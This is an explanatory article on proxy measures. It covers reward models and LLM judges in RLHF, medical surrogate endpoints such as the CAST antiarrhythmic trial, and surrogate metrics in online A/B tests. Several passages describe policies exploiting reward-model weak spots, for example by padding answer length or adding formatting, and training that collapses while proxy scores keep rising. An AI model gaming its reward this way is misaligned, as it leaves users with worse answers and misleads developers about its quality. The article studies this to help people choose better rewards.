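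An automatic check compares an answer with a known solution or runs code against a set of tests. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats this as a rubric with a single criterion. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) points out that such checks are useful only where a verifiable right answer exists. Shang and colleagues note that even then, maths checks usually ignore intermediate steps and can misread the format of an answer, and that no set of tests covers everything a program might do.

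Developers can combine automatic checks with rubrics. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work that used automatic checks for closed problems and rubrics for open-ended questions, and found that the combination worked better than either alone. The survey also covers rubrics that penalise spurious steps in a mathematical argument, which a check of the final answer would miss.

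The Nvidia researchers' results show what can happen when one proxy doesn't measure something that another does. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model first on their reward model's scores and then on a series of automatic checks, starting with whether answers followed precise instructions. ArenaHard is a test in which a language model judges the general quality of answers. IFEval contains instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

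| Stage | ArenaHard | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 70.0 | 70.8 |
| After training on the reward model | 90.1 | 50.1 |
| After all later stages | 87.9 | 90.2 |

Wang, Lee and colleagues attribute the fall in IFEval partly to a conflict between the qualities people like and following instructions strictly. Conversely, in early experiments, training on the instruction checks alone made answers worse by general standards, because a badly written summary still earned full reward if it stayed under 300 words. The researchers also kept maths problems away from the reward model after an early run that included them lost 2 percent on AIME25, a set of competition problems.

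### Base model, data and size

Developers choosing a reward model usually start with a benchmark, which measures ranking accuracy on a fixed set of examples. In RewardBench, the first widely used one, models mostly had to pick the better of two answers. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, most with one right and three wrong answers, so guessing scores 25 percent on those. A model that ranks 90 percent of pairs correctly would rank the right answer first in only about 73 percent of such examples if its mistakes were independent. The overall score is the average across six areas, including factual accuracy, safety and maths. One area, called Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without scoring one right answer much higher than another.

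Larger reward models usually score higher. Wang, Lee and colleagues built reward models on four sizes of Qwen2.5. The model with 7 billion parameters scored 92.0 on the first RewardBench, and the one with 72 billion scored 95.2. But the choice of base model and data sometimes mattered more than size, both in their tests and in those of Malik and colleagues.

The base model's strengths carry over to the reward model. In maths, reward models built on Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters beat ones built on Llama 3.1 with 70 billion. But a model that reasons well isn't always a good base. The Nvidia researchers also tried Qwen3-14B, a newer model trained to reason at length. It scored only 46.4 with its reasoning mode on and 91.7 with it off, while the older Qwen2.5 model of the same size scored 93.2. The researchers suspect Qwen3's training favoured maths and code over general preferences.

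Better training data can outweigh a large difference in model size. Among the reward models Malik and colleagues trained, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised the best RewardBench 2 score from 72.8 to 76.1. Skywork's two generations of 8-billion-parameter reward models, both built on Llama 3.1, scored 73.1 and 84.1. The choice of data also affects which skills improve. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, one public preference dataset improved safety and the rejection of off-topic answers, another improved factual accuracy, and combining them gave the best average score for every base model.

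But more data doesn't always help. The Nvidia researchers also tried a 72-billion-parameter base model that had already been trained on about 15 million preferences. It led early in training but finished at 94.1, behind the 95.2 of the same model without that earlier training. The two studies also differ on how long to train. Nvidia's researchers got their best results from a single pass through the data, but eight of the 18 best reward models in the other study had made two passes.

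### Does a higher benchmark score mean a better policy?

A reward model's benchmark score is itself a proxy for the quality of the policy that the model will train, which takes a lot of work to measure. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) measured that quality for nine reward models. Each reward model scored 16 answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts, and the top-scoring answer to each prompt became the preferred answer in a training pair. The researchers used DPO to train a copy of Llama on each set of pairs, then collected 12,190 votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers without knowing which models wrote them.

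The original Llama model had a rating of 1178. Training with five of the nine reward models raised the rating, to as high as 1216, while training with the other four lowered it slightly, within the margin of error. The largest reward model, Nemotron-4-340B, produced the lowest rating, 1172. The policy trained with InternLM2's 20-billion-parameter reward model was rated 1173, compared with 1204 for the policy trained with its 7-billion-parameter one.

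Accuracy on human preferences predicted these ratings best, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation was slightly higher, at 0.80, when the researchers judged each reward model by its weaker subject areas. They attributed this to training, which exploits any weak spot in a reward model. Scores on the first RewardBench were negatively correlated with the ratings. All nine reward models were popular and high-scoring, so the benchmark may not have distinguished well between them. Malik and colleagues also suspect that developers tuned their models to the benchmark, because scores on the two RewardBench versions agreed less well for other developers' models than for Malik and colleagues' own.

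Later studies found correlations ranging from below zero to 0.87. In the table, the row with 113 reward models comes from Malik and colleagues, the rows with six come from Ma and colleagues, and the row with 13 comes from Shang and colleagues. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven generative judges.

| Use of the reward model | Number compared | Correlation between accuracy and result |
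|---|---|---|
| DPO | 9 | 0.77 |
| Best-of-16 | 113 | 0.87 |
| Best-of-16, individual users' wishes | 6 | 0.26 |
| Reinforcement learning, individual users' wishes | 6 | 0.37 |
| Reinforcement learning, generative judges | 7 | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| Reinforcement learning | 13 | below 0.4, sometimes negative |

Both high correlations come from experiments in which the reward model scored only answers from the starting policy. Best-of-16 never changes the policy, and in the DPO experiment the reward models scored all the answers before training began. In reinforcement learning, the policy changes and the reward model scores its new answers, which may be very different from those in the benchmark. Over thousands of updates, training can reinforce answers that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. The policy's speed of learning also depends on the gaps between scores, while best-of-n uses only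 their order.

The low figure for best-of-16 in the third row seems to contradict this explanation, but it rests on only six reward models. With so few, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be distinguishable from chance. These numbers don't support Ma and colleagues' description of their benchmark as a faithful predictor of results, though it did better than the two benchmarks they compared it with. The figure of 0.87 comes from 113 reward models that ranged from poor to excellent. Such a wide range makes a high correlation easier to reach, so the figure doesn't mean that the benchmark can pick the best of several good models.

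Scores on separate skills also help predict best-of-n results. The maths score on RewardBench 2 predicted results on maths and programming tests especially well, and the factual accuracy score was the best single predictor of the overall result.

### Why the reward model's origin matters

Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning. The starting policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI that averaged 54.1 over nine tests. Reward models with low benchmark scores tended to produce worse policies. Those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced about equally good policies, which averaged roughly the 60.3 that the same starting model reaches with DPO. Benchmark accuracy was therefore useful mainly for ruling out bad reward models.

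Some of the highest-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy at all. They were built on Llama 3.1 Instruct, which comes from the same pretrained model as Tulu but was trained differently afterwards. Reward models of different origin still did worse when the researchers changed the strength of the KL penalty. Reward models also did worse, though by less, when their training prompts differed from those used in reinforcement learning. The researchers advise developers to apply a top reward model's recipe to their own base model instead of downloading that reward model.

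Similarly, the Nvidia researchers found that prompts missing from their reward model's training data often made reinforcement learning unstable or caused it to collapse, so they took their prompts from that data. But the reward model and the policy don't always need to share an origin. Theirs came from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 respectively, and training still raised the ArenaHard score by 20 points. A much larger reward model may handle unfamiliar answers better, although neither study tested this directly.

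The size of the reward model made a clear difference when Wang, Lee and colleagues used different reward models to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy raised its score largely by writing longer answers, and its ArenaHard result was much lower when the test corrected for style. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, answer length was much more stable and the policy did about 3 percent better on AIME25, though programming results differed by less than 1 percent. The two reward models were only three points apart on the first RewardBench.

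Training on the smaller reward model also required more safeguards. It broke down after about 350 steps, even with a KL penalty. Averaging the loss differently and squeezing the scores into a range from −1 to 1 extended stable training to 950 steps. Training a different policy on the larger reward model was stable without any of these measures, including the KL penalty. This fits the earlier result that a closer proxy needs a weaker penalty, though in theory some penalty would still be needed.

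### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Accuracy also doesn't show why a reward model prefers an answer. Lai and colleagues compared two generative judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that were almost equally accurate on three benchmarks. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, the judges scored 74.1 and 74.7 percent. The researchers then used each judge to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B. The proxy reward rose steadily in both cases, but the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed, while the one trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of maths, science, programming and conversation.

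The judges differed in their reasons. In one of the paper's examples, a user writes that a presentation went terribly, and the judge compares a sympathetic answer with a clinical one. A judge may correctly choose the sympathetic answer, but only because it uses bullet points. A policy trained on such verdicts can learn to add bullet points and may never learn to be sympathetic.

Lai and colleagues measure what they call *spurious correctness*, the share of correct verdicts whose reasons don't match a reference explanation. On HelpSteer3 it was 59 percent for RRM-32B and 40 percent for Qwen3-14B. They also define a stricter score, the share of all examples in which both the verdict and the reasons are right. Across the seven judges, this score's correlation with training results ranged from 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the benchmark.

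Some of the judges were then trained further, either on verdicts alone or on verdicts and reasons. The table gives each judge's results on HelpSteer3 and the average test score of the policy trained with it. The policy's average score before this training was 53.9.

| Judge | Right verdict (%) | Right verdict and reasons (%) | Policy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9 | 39.5 | 58.1 |
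| Trained on verdicts | 72.9 | 40.4 | 57.6 |
| Trained on verdicts and reasons | 73.1 | 47.8 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 44.5 | 59.1 |
| Trained on verdicts | 75.5 | 40.1 | 59.4 |
| Trained on verdicts and reasons | 76.3 | 54.0 | 61.7 |

Training the larger judge only on verdicts made its verdicts slightly more accurate but its reasons worse. Training on verdicts and reasons together improved both, and the policies trained with these judges performed best.

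Among these six judges, however, plain accuracy correlates with the policy's result at 0.81, not far below the stricter score's 0.90. The much lower correlation of 0.37 that Lai and colleagues report for accuracy on this benchmark is therefore largely due to the seventh judge, RRM-32B. Checking reasons was most useful for spotting the one judge that would ruin the policy, and choosing such a judge is the mistake a developer most needs to avoid.

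Another weakness is that the same Google model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote or compiled the reference explanations and decided whether a judge's reasons matched them. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used reasons from human experts instead. One of its examples asks for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips. The experts listed four points, including that the first answer never named the game and went over the limit. Two OpenAI models, o3 and the smaller o3-mini, correctly preferred the second answer, but o3 found three of the four points and o3-mini found none. While o3 checked the length and noticed the missing name, o3-mini praised the emojis and accepted the second answer's claim to be under 100 characters.

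Among 19 models used as judges, the best found only about 40 percent of the experts' points. Rewarding a judge for its reasons as well as its verdict raised the share of these points it found from 25 to 37 percent. A policy trained with such a judge also improved by 7 percent on creative writing. Both studies favour training on reasons, but a judge could learn to list good reasons while still deciding by length or format.

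### Harm-aware ranking accuracy

Most reward models give no reasons to check. Shang and colleagues keep ranking accuracy but try to count only the mistakes that are likely to affect training. Errors on answers with below-average scores usually do no harm, so their measure ignores them. Let V be the average score of the starting policy's own answers to a prompt. Then

harm-aware accuracy = share of examples in which the highest score of a rejected answer < max{score(y⁺), V}.

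Suppose V is 0.5, the preferred answer scores 0.2 and the only rejected answer scores 0.4. This is a mistake under ordinary accuracy but not under harm-aware accuracy. If the rejected answer scored 0.7, it would be a mistake under both. Because V depends on the policy, the same reward model can have different harm-aware accuracies for different language models. Computing V requires sampling answers from the policy, which takes little compute compared with training.

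A reward model that scored every answer in the test below V would get 100 percent on this measure, even if it ranked them all backwards. If those answers included the best ones available, training would make the best answers rarer.

Shang and colleagues tested the measure with 13 reward models and four small language models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. They trained each language model with each reward model three times and recorded the average rise in target value, using another reward model, ArmoRM, as the target. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted this rise better than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy usually lost less of the possible gain than choosing by ordinary accuracy. A version of the measure that gave more weight to answers the language model was likely to produce did not consistently help.

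All the correlations were below 0.4, and some were negative, even though the researchers measured accuracy on the training prompts and used ArmoRM for both the correct rankings and the final results. A mismatch between the benchmark's standard of quality and the target therefore cannot explain the weak correlations. Shang and colleagues conclude that reliable evaluation may require more than adjusting the ranking accuracy metric. Every version they tested uses a fixed set of answers, so it can miss a reward model's errors on answers that the policy learns to give only during training.

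## How medicine and online experiments validate surrogates

Doctors and technology companies often rely on *surrogates*, outcomes they measure in place of ones that take too long to observe. A scan can show within months whether a tumour has shrunk, but waiting for enough deaths to compare two treatments may take a decade. Like reward models, surrogates can look good on existing data and then fail when people act on them.

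A surrogate can predict how patients will fare without predicting how a treatment will affect them. For example, grey hair predicts death, but dyeing it doesn't prolong life. This is the causal variant of Goodhart's law, and it is harder to recognise when the surrogate looks like a cause of the outcome, as irregular heartbeats did in the 1980s.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. Survivors with these beats are more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppress the beats, but doctors did not know whether suppressing them saved lives.

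The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) was designed to answer the question. Its registry entry, Veeva's *cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial cast*, describes a randomised trial in which neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking an active drug. Twenty-seven centres began enrolling patients in June 1987, with a target of 4,400. Participants had survived a heart attack six days to two years earlier, had at least six extra heartbeats an hour, and had mild symptoms or none.

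Before the main trial, doctors tested the drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine on 2,309 patients. According to *Preliminary report* (1989) in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, one of the drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them. Only these patients entered the main trial, which randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo. The design favoured the surrogate, because a drug had already improved it in everyone in the main trial.

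The table gives the results for encainide and flecainide after an average of ten months.

| Event | Drug (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from arrhythmia, or cardiac arrest survived | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) | 3.6 |
| Death from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) | 2.5 |

The 95 percent confidence interval for the relative risk of death ran from 1.6 to 4.5, so chance is a poor explanation. The organisers stopped both drugs in April 1989. In the final count, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. Most of the extra deaths came from arrhythmia, but other heart problems killed 17 patients on the drugs and 5 on placebo. The researchers could not explain how the drugs caused these deaths.

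Moricizine went on to a second trial, CAST-II. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) explains that the organisers changed the entry rules to find patients at higher risk of serious arrhythmias, who presumably had more to gain. According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, they stopped this trial too because more patients died on the drug, even though it suppressed the extra beats.

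The results do not show that these drugs harm everyone. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* criticises doctors for applying the results to heart conditions that CAST never studied. A surrogate that fails for one group of patients may work for another, so each use needs its own evidence.

### Prentice's criteria

In 1989, the year CAST stopped the two drugs, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal standard for surrogates. As Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, explain, a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. The surrogate has to predict the outcome, and it also has to satisfy

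risk of the outcome, given surrogate and treatment = risk of the outcome, given surrogate alone.

For a valid surrogate, once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate value, knowing which treatment the patient received should not improve the prediction of the outcome. In CAST, two patients with the same number of extra heartbeats would face the same risk of death, whether they took flecainide or placebo. If more extra beats also meant more risk, a drug that reduced them would reduce deaths. The drugs increased deaths, so they must have affected the risk in some other way.

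Researchers usually check four conditions in trial data. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of multiple sclerosis, gives them as follows:

- The treatment significantly improves the true outcome.
- The treatment significantly improves the surrogate.
- The surrogate and the true outcome are significantly correlated.
- After adjustment for the surrogate, the treatment no longer has a significant effect on the true outcome.

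The last condition is the hardest to meet because the surrogate has to capture all of the treatment's effects on the outcome, including its side effects. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls this "a very high, and probably unrealistic standard".

It is also hard to verify. A trial with too few patients may fail to detect a remaining effect, and *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* cites this lack of statistical power as a main reason why one trial is rarely enough. If a drug prevents 20 deaths and the surrogate explains only ten of them, the surrogate still passes when the trial cannot distinguish the other ten from chance.

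Adjusting for the surrogate can also undo the benefit of randomisation. Random assignment makes the treated and untreated groups similar overall, but treated and untreated patients with the same surrogate value can still differ. A patient who still has many extra heartbeats on a drug that suppresses them probably has a sicker heart than a placebo patient with the same number. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* notes that Prentice's statistical model ignores such common causes of the surrogate and the outcome, so a surrogate can meet the criteria without any causal link between the treatment's effects on the two.

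### Association across patients and across trials

Researchers can ask whether a surrogate has predicted treatment effects across many trials, rather than whether it explains everything in one. In *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022) distinguish two kinds of association. *Patient-level* association means that patients with better surrogate values have better outcomes. *Trial-level* association means that treatments with larger effects on the surrogate have larger effects on the outcome. Any group of patients can provide evidence of patient-level association, but evidence of trial-level association requires several randomised trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome.

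Suppose, for example, that half of all patients have mild cancer and half have severe cancer. Under standard treatment, the tumour disappears in 90 percent of mild cases and 10 percent of severe ones, while 95 percent of mild patients and 15 percent of severe patients survive for five years. Within each group, survival does not depend on whether the tumour disappears. Overall, though, 87 percent of patients whose tumour disappears survive, compared with 23 percent of the rest, because most patients whose tumour disappears had mild cancer.

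Suppose four new drugs make more tumours disappear and affect survival by separate routes. The table's middle column shows the survival gain you would predict from the 64-point difference between patients.

| Extra tumours that disappear (percentage points) | Predicted gain in survival (points) | Actual gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.6 | 3 |
| 8 | 5.1 | 0 |
| 12 | 7.7 | 1 |
| 16 | 10.2 | 3 |

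Statisticians measure trial-level association by R², the share of the variation in treatment effects on the outcome that effects on the surrogate account for. Here R² is about 0.01, so the surrogate is useless for choosing among the four drugs, even though it is excellent for telling patients what to expect.

Breast cancer trials showed a similar pattern. Some patients take drugs before surgery, and sometimes no cancer is left in the tissue that surgeons remove. Across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with no cancer left had a 56 percent lower rate of relapse and other serious setbacks. But the trial-level R² was only 0.03, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.25. A lung cancer meta-analysis, *Pathological response in resectable non–small cell lung cancer*, found a similarly weak R² of 0.10 for survival, though its 12 trials involved only small differences in the surrogate.

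Other surrogates do much better. In one type of early breast cancer, Buyse and colleagues tested the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies as a surrogate for survival. The trial-level R² was 0.85 after they excluded one outlying trial. Some of this agreement arises because deaths count towards both measures, but the surrogate could still roughly halve the length of a trial. It took about six years for a fifth of patients to relapse or die, and about 13 years for a fifth to die.

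In the example with four drugs, cancer severity is a *confounder* because it affects both the surrogate and the outcome. Buyse and colleagues give two other reasons why patient-level association may not carry over to trials. A treatment can affect survival directly, for example through toxic side effects that increase with its benefits. Doctors may also respond to the surrogate by giving stronger treatment to patients whose tumours remain, so that a drug that leaves more tumours behind can have the same survival as a better one. Even a surrogate that lies on the only path from treatment to survival can lose its trial-level association in this way.

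Trial-level association can also weaken over time. In ten trials in advanced bowel cancer, treatment effects on the time until the disease worsened predicted effects on survival with an R² of 0.98. A later analysis of 22 trials found an R² of 0.46. Buyse and colleagues link the fall to the growing number of treatments available to patients after their disease worsens.

Some health agencies set a minimum R², but a regulator cannot tell from a high R² alone how large an effect on the surrogate needs to be. Weir and Taylor describe a practical measure, the *surrogate threshold effect*, the smallest effect on the surrogate from which one can conclude that the true outcome improves too. This threshold is higher when the trial-level association is weaker.

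### The surrogate paradox

Relying on the surrogate exaggerates the benefits in the example with four drugs, but it can also get the direction of the effect wrong. In the *surrogate paradox*, a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses drugs for irregular heartbeats as its example.

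*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) points out that the paradox can occur even when the surrogate truly causes better outcomes. Suppose each extra point on the surrogate gives half of all patients three more months of life and costs the other half one month. Raising everybody's surrogate by one point then adds a month on average. Now suppose a treatment's only effect is to raise the surrogate by two points in the patients whom this harms. The average surrogate rises by one point, but average survival falls by one month.

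*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox:

- In both the treated and the untreated group, patients with higher surrogate values tend to have better outcomes.
- For every surrogate value s, at least as large a share of treated as of untreated patients score above s.
- Among patients with the same surrogate value, the treated do at least as well as the untreated.

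To prove this, we first replace the untreated group's mix of surrogate values with the treated group's, while keeping the untreated group's average outcome at each value. The overall average cannot fall, because the new mix is at least as high and higher values go with better outcomes. We then replace the average outcome at each value with the treated group's. The overall average again cannot fall, and it now equals the treated group's average.

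If all patients in the months-of-life example start with the same surrogate value, the treated patients with the highest values are the ones who lose two months, so higher values no longer go with better outcomes. In CAST, the comparison at equal surrogate values is the most likely to have failed, because the drugs did harm that the count of extra beats did not measure.

That comparison requires data on the true outcome under treatment, which nobody has for a new drug, so researchers have to rely on an earlier study. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) proposes estimating how likely the paradox is in a new study if the link between surrogate and outcome differs from the earlier one. A treatment that does no harm on average can still harm some patients. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) describes work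 from 2021 that bounds the share of individuals whom a treatment could harm despite improving their surrogate.

### Cancer drugs approved on surrogates

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has used surrogates on a large scale since 1992, when it introduced accelerated approval for drugs against serious diseases. A company can start selling a drug that improves a surrogate the FDA considers reasonably likely to predict benefit, but must then run a confirmatory trial. Three studies have counted how often cancer drugs went on to show a benefit, treating each use of a drug against a particular cancer as a separate case.

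*Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), an article from the American Association for Cancer Research, reports a count by Edward Cliff, Ian Liu and Aaron Kesselheim. The other two counts come from *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) and *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025).

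| Study | Approvals counted | Benefit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff, Liu and Kesselheim | 46 from 2013–2017 | Clinical benefit | 43% |
| Tibau and colleagues | 102 from 1992–2022 that later became regular approvals | Longer survival | 33% |
| Naci and colleagues | 90 from 2012–2020 | Longer survival | 30% |

The shares are low partly because the effect on survival is unknown for many approvals. Naci and colleagues classed 27 approvals as extending survival, 30 as not extending it and 33 as unknown, so 47 percent of the 57 with a known effect extended survival. Quality of life also matters to patients. In Tibau and colleagues' sample, 14 of the 35 confirmatory trials that had reported on quality of life found an improvement.

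Drugs can also receive regular approval without evidence that they extend survival. The FDA had granted regular approval in 51 of the 90 cases that Naci and colleagues studied, but only 25 of the 51 had evidence of longer survival. The other 26 approvals rested on surrogates, so one surrogate had in effect confirmed another. The time taken to reach regular approval was more informative. In Tibau and colleagues' study, the median was 2.2 years for drugs that extended survival and 3.7 years for the rest.

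Naci and colleagues estimate that early access still added about 76,000 years of life among patients in Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, at an extra cost of $20.1 billion. Three approvals accounted for 68 percent of those years. To, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway*, found that most of the drugs they studied in ordinary care had better outcomes than existing treatments. Most of these researchers work for the drug company Genentech, and because patients were not randomised, those who received the new drugs may have differed from the others.

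None of these studies can measure how well surrogates separate good drugs from bad ones, because they leave out drugs that did badly on the surrogate and were never approved. They do show that a promising surrogate result is far from a guarantee of longer life.

### Short-term metrics and the surrogate index

Technology companies can test surrogates on many more interventions than doctors can. A large online platform may run more than 10,000 *A/B tests* a year, in which random groups of users see different versions of a product. Most last a few weeks at most, but the company cares about results over months or years. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the views of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities on how to evaluate long-term effects.

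The experts largely agreed that short-term and long-term effects rarely have opposite signs. The simplest surrogate is the short-term version of the long-term metric, such as using this week's daily users to predict daily users in six months, and they found it hard to improve on. But Sigerson and colleagues note that systematic public evidence is scarce.

Changes to content quality are an exception. Facebook switched off some of its quality rules, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Viewing time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks but had risen above that of a comparison group after three months.

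A *surrogate index*, which Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang developed, combines many short-term measures into one prediction. The analyst uses past data to estimate

μ(s, x) = average long-term outcome of people with short-term measures s and background x,

and then calculates μ for everybody in the new experiment. The estimated long-term effect is the average of μ in the treated group minus its average in the control group.

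*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists the assumptions behind this method. The experiment must assign treatments fairly, which randomisation ensures. The treatment must provide no further information about the outcome once s and x are known, which is Prentice's main requirement. The link between short-term measures and the outcome must be the same in the past data as in the experiment. Adding more short-term measures makes it more plausible that they capture the whole effect, but does not remove confounding. For example, people with more free time may watch more videos this week and also keep their subscription for longer. The index then wrongly attributes the effect of free time to watching videos. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that such confounding exaggerates long-term effects and can lead to the surrogate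 paradox.

The index can still support good decisions. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared rules for choosing which customers to target. Rules based on revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing practice. After the first month, estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from the effect on actual revenue over 18 months.

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) reports a broader test at Netflix. The index agreed with the two-month results in about 95 percent of cases. But about 79 percent of tests showed no significant effect at two months, so always predicting no effect would have been right in about 79 percent of cases. If Netflix had launched every change with a significant gain on the index, 79 percent of those launches would have had a significant gain at two months. Netflix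 would have missed 35 percent of the changes that had a significant gain at two months. Two months is a short time for judging long-term effects.

### Choosing a metric from past experiments

A company with many completed experiments can measure trial-level association directly. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, define the quality of a metric as the correlation between its measured effect in a test and the true long-term effect:

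quality = r/√(1 + noise/signal).

Here r is the correlation between the true effects on the metric and on the long-term outcome across experiments. The signal is the variance of the metric's true effects, and the noise is the variance of the measurement error in a single test. The numerator is larger for metrics that agree with the long-term outcome, and the denominator is larger for insensitive metrics, whose true effects are small compared with the noise.

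Noise falls in proportion to the number of users in a test, so the best metric depends on the test's size. Suppose return visits have an r of 0.9 and clicks have an r of 0.5. In a test with one million users, the noise-to-signal ratio is 8 for return visits and 0.5 for clicks.

| Users in the test | Quality of return visits | Quality of clicks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| 10 million | 0.67 | 0.49 |
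| 100 million | 0.87 | 0.50 |

Clicks are the better metric in experiments with fewer than about 2.8 million users, even though return visits agree much more closely with the target. As with reward models, a cruder proxy can work better than a closer one if it gives a stronger signal.

Tripuraneni and colleagues tried this on 307 past tests of a recommendation system. They built a weighted average of three metrics, with weights that varied with the size of each test. In the table, sensitivity is the share of tests in which a metric shows a significant effect. The agreement score is the number of tests in which the metric and the long-term outcome move significantly in the same direction, minus the number in which they move in opposite directions, rescaled.

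| Metric | Sensitivity | Agreement score | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric 1 | 0.062 | 0.611 | 0.174 |
| Metric 2 | 0.368 | 0.222 | 0.258 |
| Metric 3 | 0.166 | 0.104 | 0.030 |
| Fixed weights | 0.182 | 0.611 | 0.279 |
| Weights that vary with test size | 0.181 | 0.666 | 0.302 |

Metric 1 agrees with the long-term outcome far better than Metric 2, but its quality is lower because it so rarely shows a clear effect. Combining metrics helps, though even the best combination predicts the outcome only weakly. If effects follow a bell curve around zero, a metric with a quality of 0.302 matches the direction of the long-term effect in about 60 percent of tests.

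Raw results from past experiments can make a metric look much better than it is. If chance puts slightly more active users in one group, both the metric and the long-term outcome will look better there, even if the product change does nothing. Patient-level association can thus be mistaken for trial-level association. In a simulation by Tripuraneni and colleagues, the true effects on the metric and the outcome had a correlation of 0.2, but the simulation's settings imply a correlation of 0.53 between the measured effects. Tripuraneni and colleagues use a statistical model to separate true effects from noise. Sigerson and colleagues describe a simpler remedy, which splits each experiment's users at random and compares the effect on the metric in one half with the effect on the outcome in the other.

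### Interventions like the planned one

Even clean estimates apply only to experiments like those that produced them. The experts in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop generally agreed that a surrogate learned from notification tests could badly mislead a team changing a ranking algorithm. The two interventions can move the same metric through different mechanisms. Buyse and colleagues give the same warning about drugs that work in a new way.

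A short-term metric can also stop predicting the long-term outcome when a team targets it directly. Suppose that in past tests, changes that brought users back after 7 days also tended to keep them after 60. If a team then sent everyone a notification every seven days, the 7-day figure would rise, but the past tests contain no evidence that users brought back this way would stay.

A proxy needs to be validated on interventions similar to the planned one, including in the size of the changes they cause. Companies usually end ordinary experiments early when the effects are very large, whether good or bad, so their long-term records consist mostly of modest changes. A surrogate fitted to those records is least reliable for the large changes that strong optimisation produces.

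## Testing a reward by optimising it

Companies' records contain few large changes, but the developer of a language model can produce such changes on purpose, by optimising a candidate reward harder than planned before anyone relies on the result. The test has five steps:

1. Choose a judge of the target that played no part in building the candidate rewards, such as a panel of experts, an automatic check or a much larger reward model.
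2. Collect prompts like those the policy will face, and draw a large pool of answers to each from the reference policy.
3. For each candidate, apply best-of-n with rising n, or train a policy briefly and save copies along the way.
4. At every stage, record the candidate's own score, the judge's score and the distance from the reference policy.
5. Compare the judge's scores for different candidates at equal distances, including distances well beyond the one planned for the final policy.

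Gao and colleagues followed this plan in their experiments, with the gold reward model as the judge. The table shows the same plan applied to proxies P and Q, with the target itself as the judge. The reference policy is the one that produces E 1 percent of the time. Distances are true KL divergences in nats.

| n | P: distance | P: own score | P: target | Q: distance | Q: target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
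| 1 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 1.40 | 1.01 | 0.85 | 1.33 | 0.99 |
| 64 | 2.23 | 1.05 | 0.53 | 1.40 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 4.09 | 1.09 | 0.08 | 1.40 | 1.00 |

P's own score rises in every row, even after the target peaks at n = 7 and starts to fall. A developer who stopped the test at n = 4 would not see the fall and would choose P.

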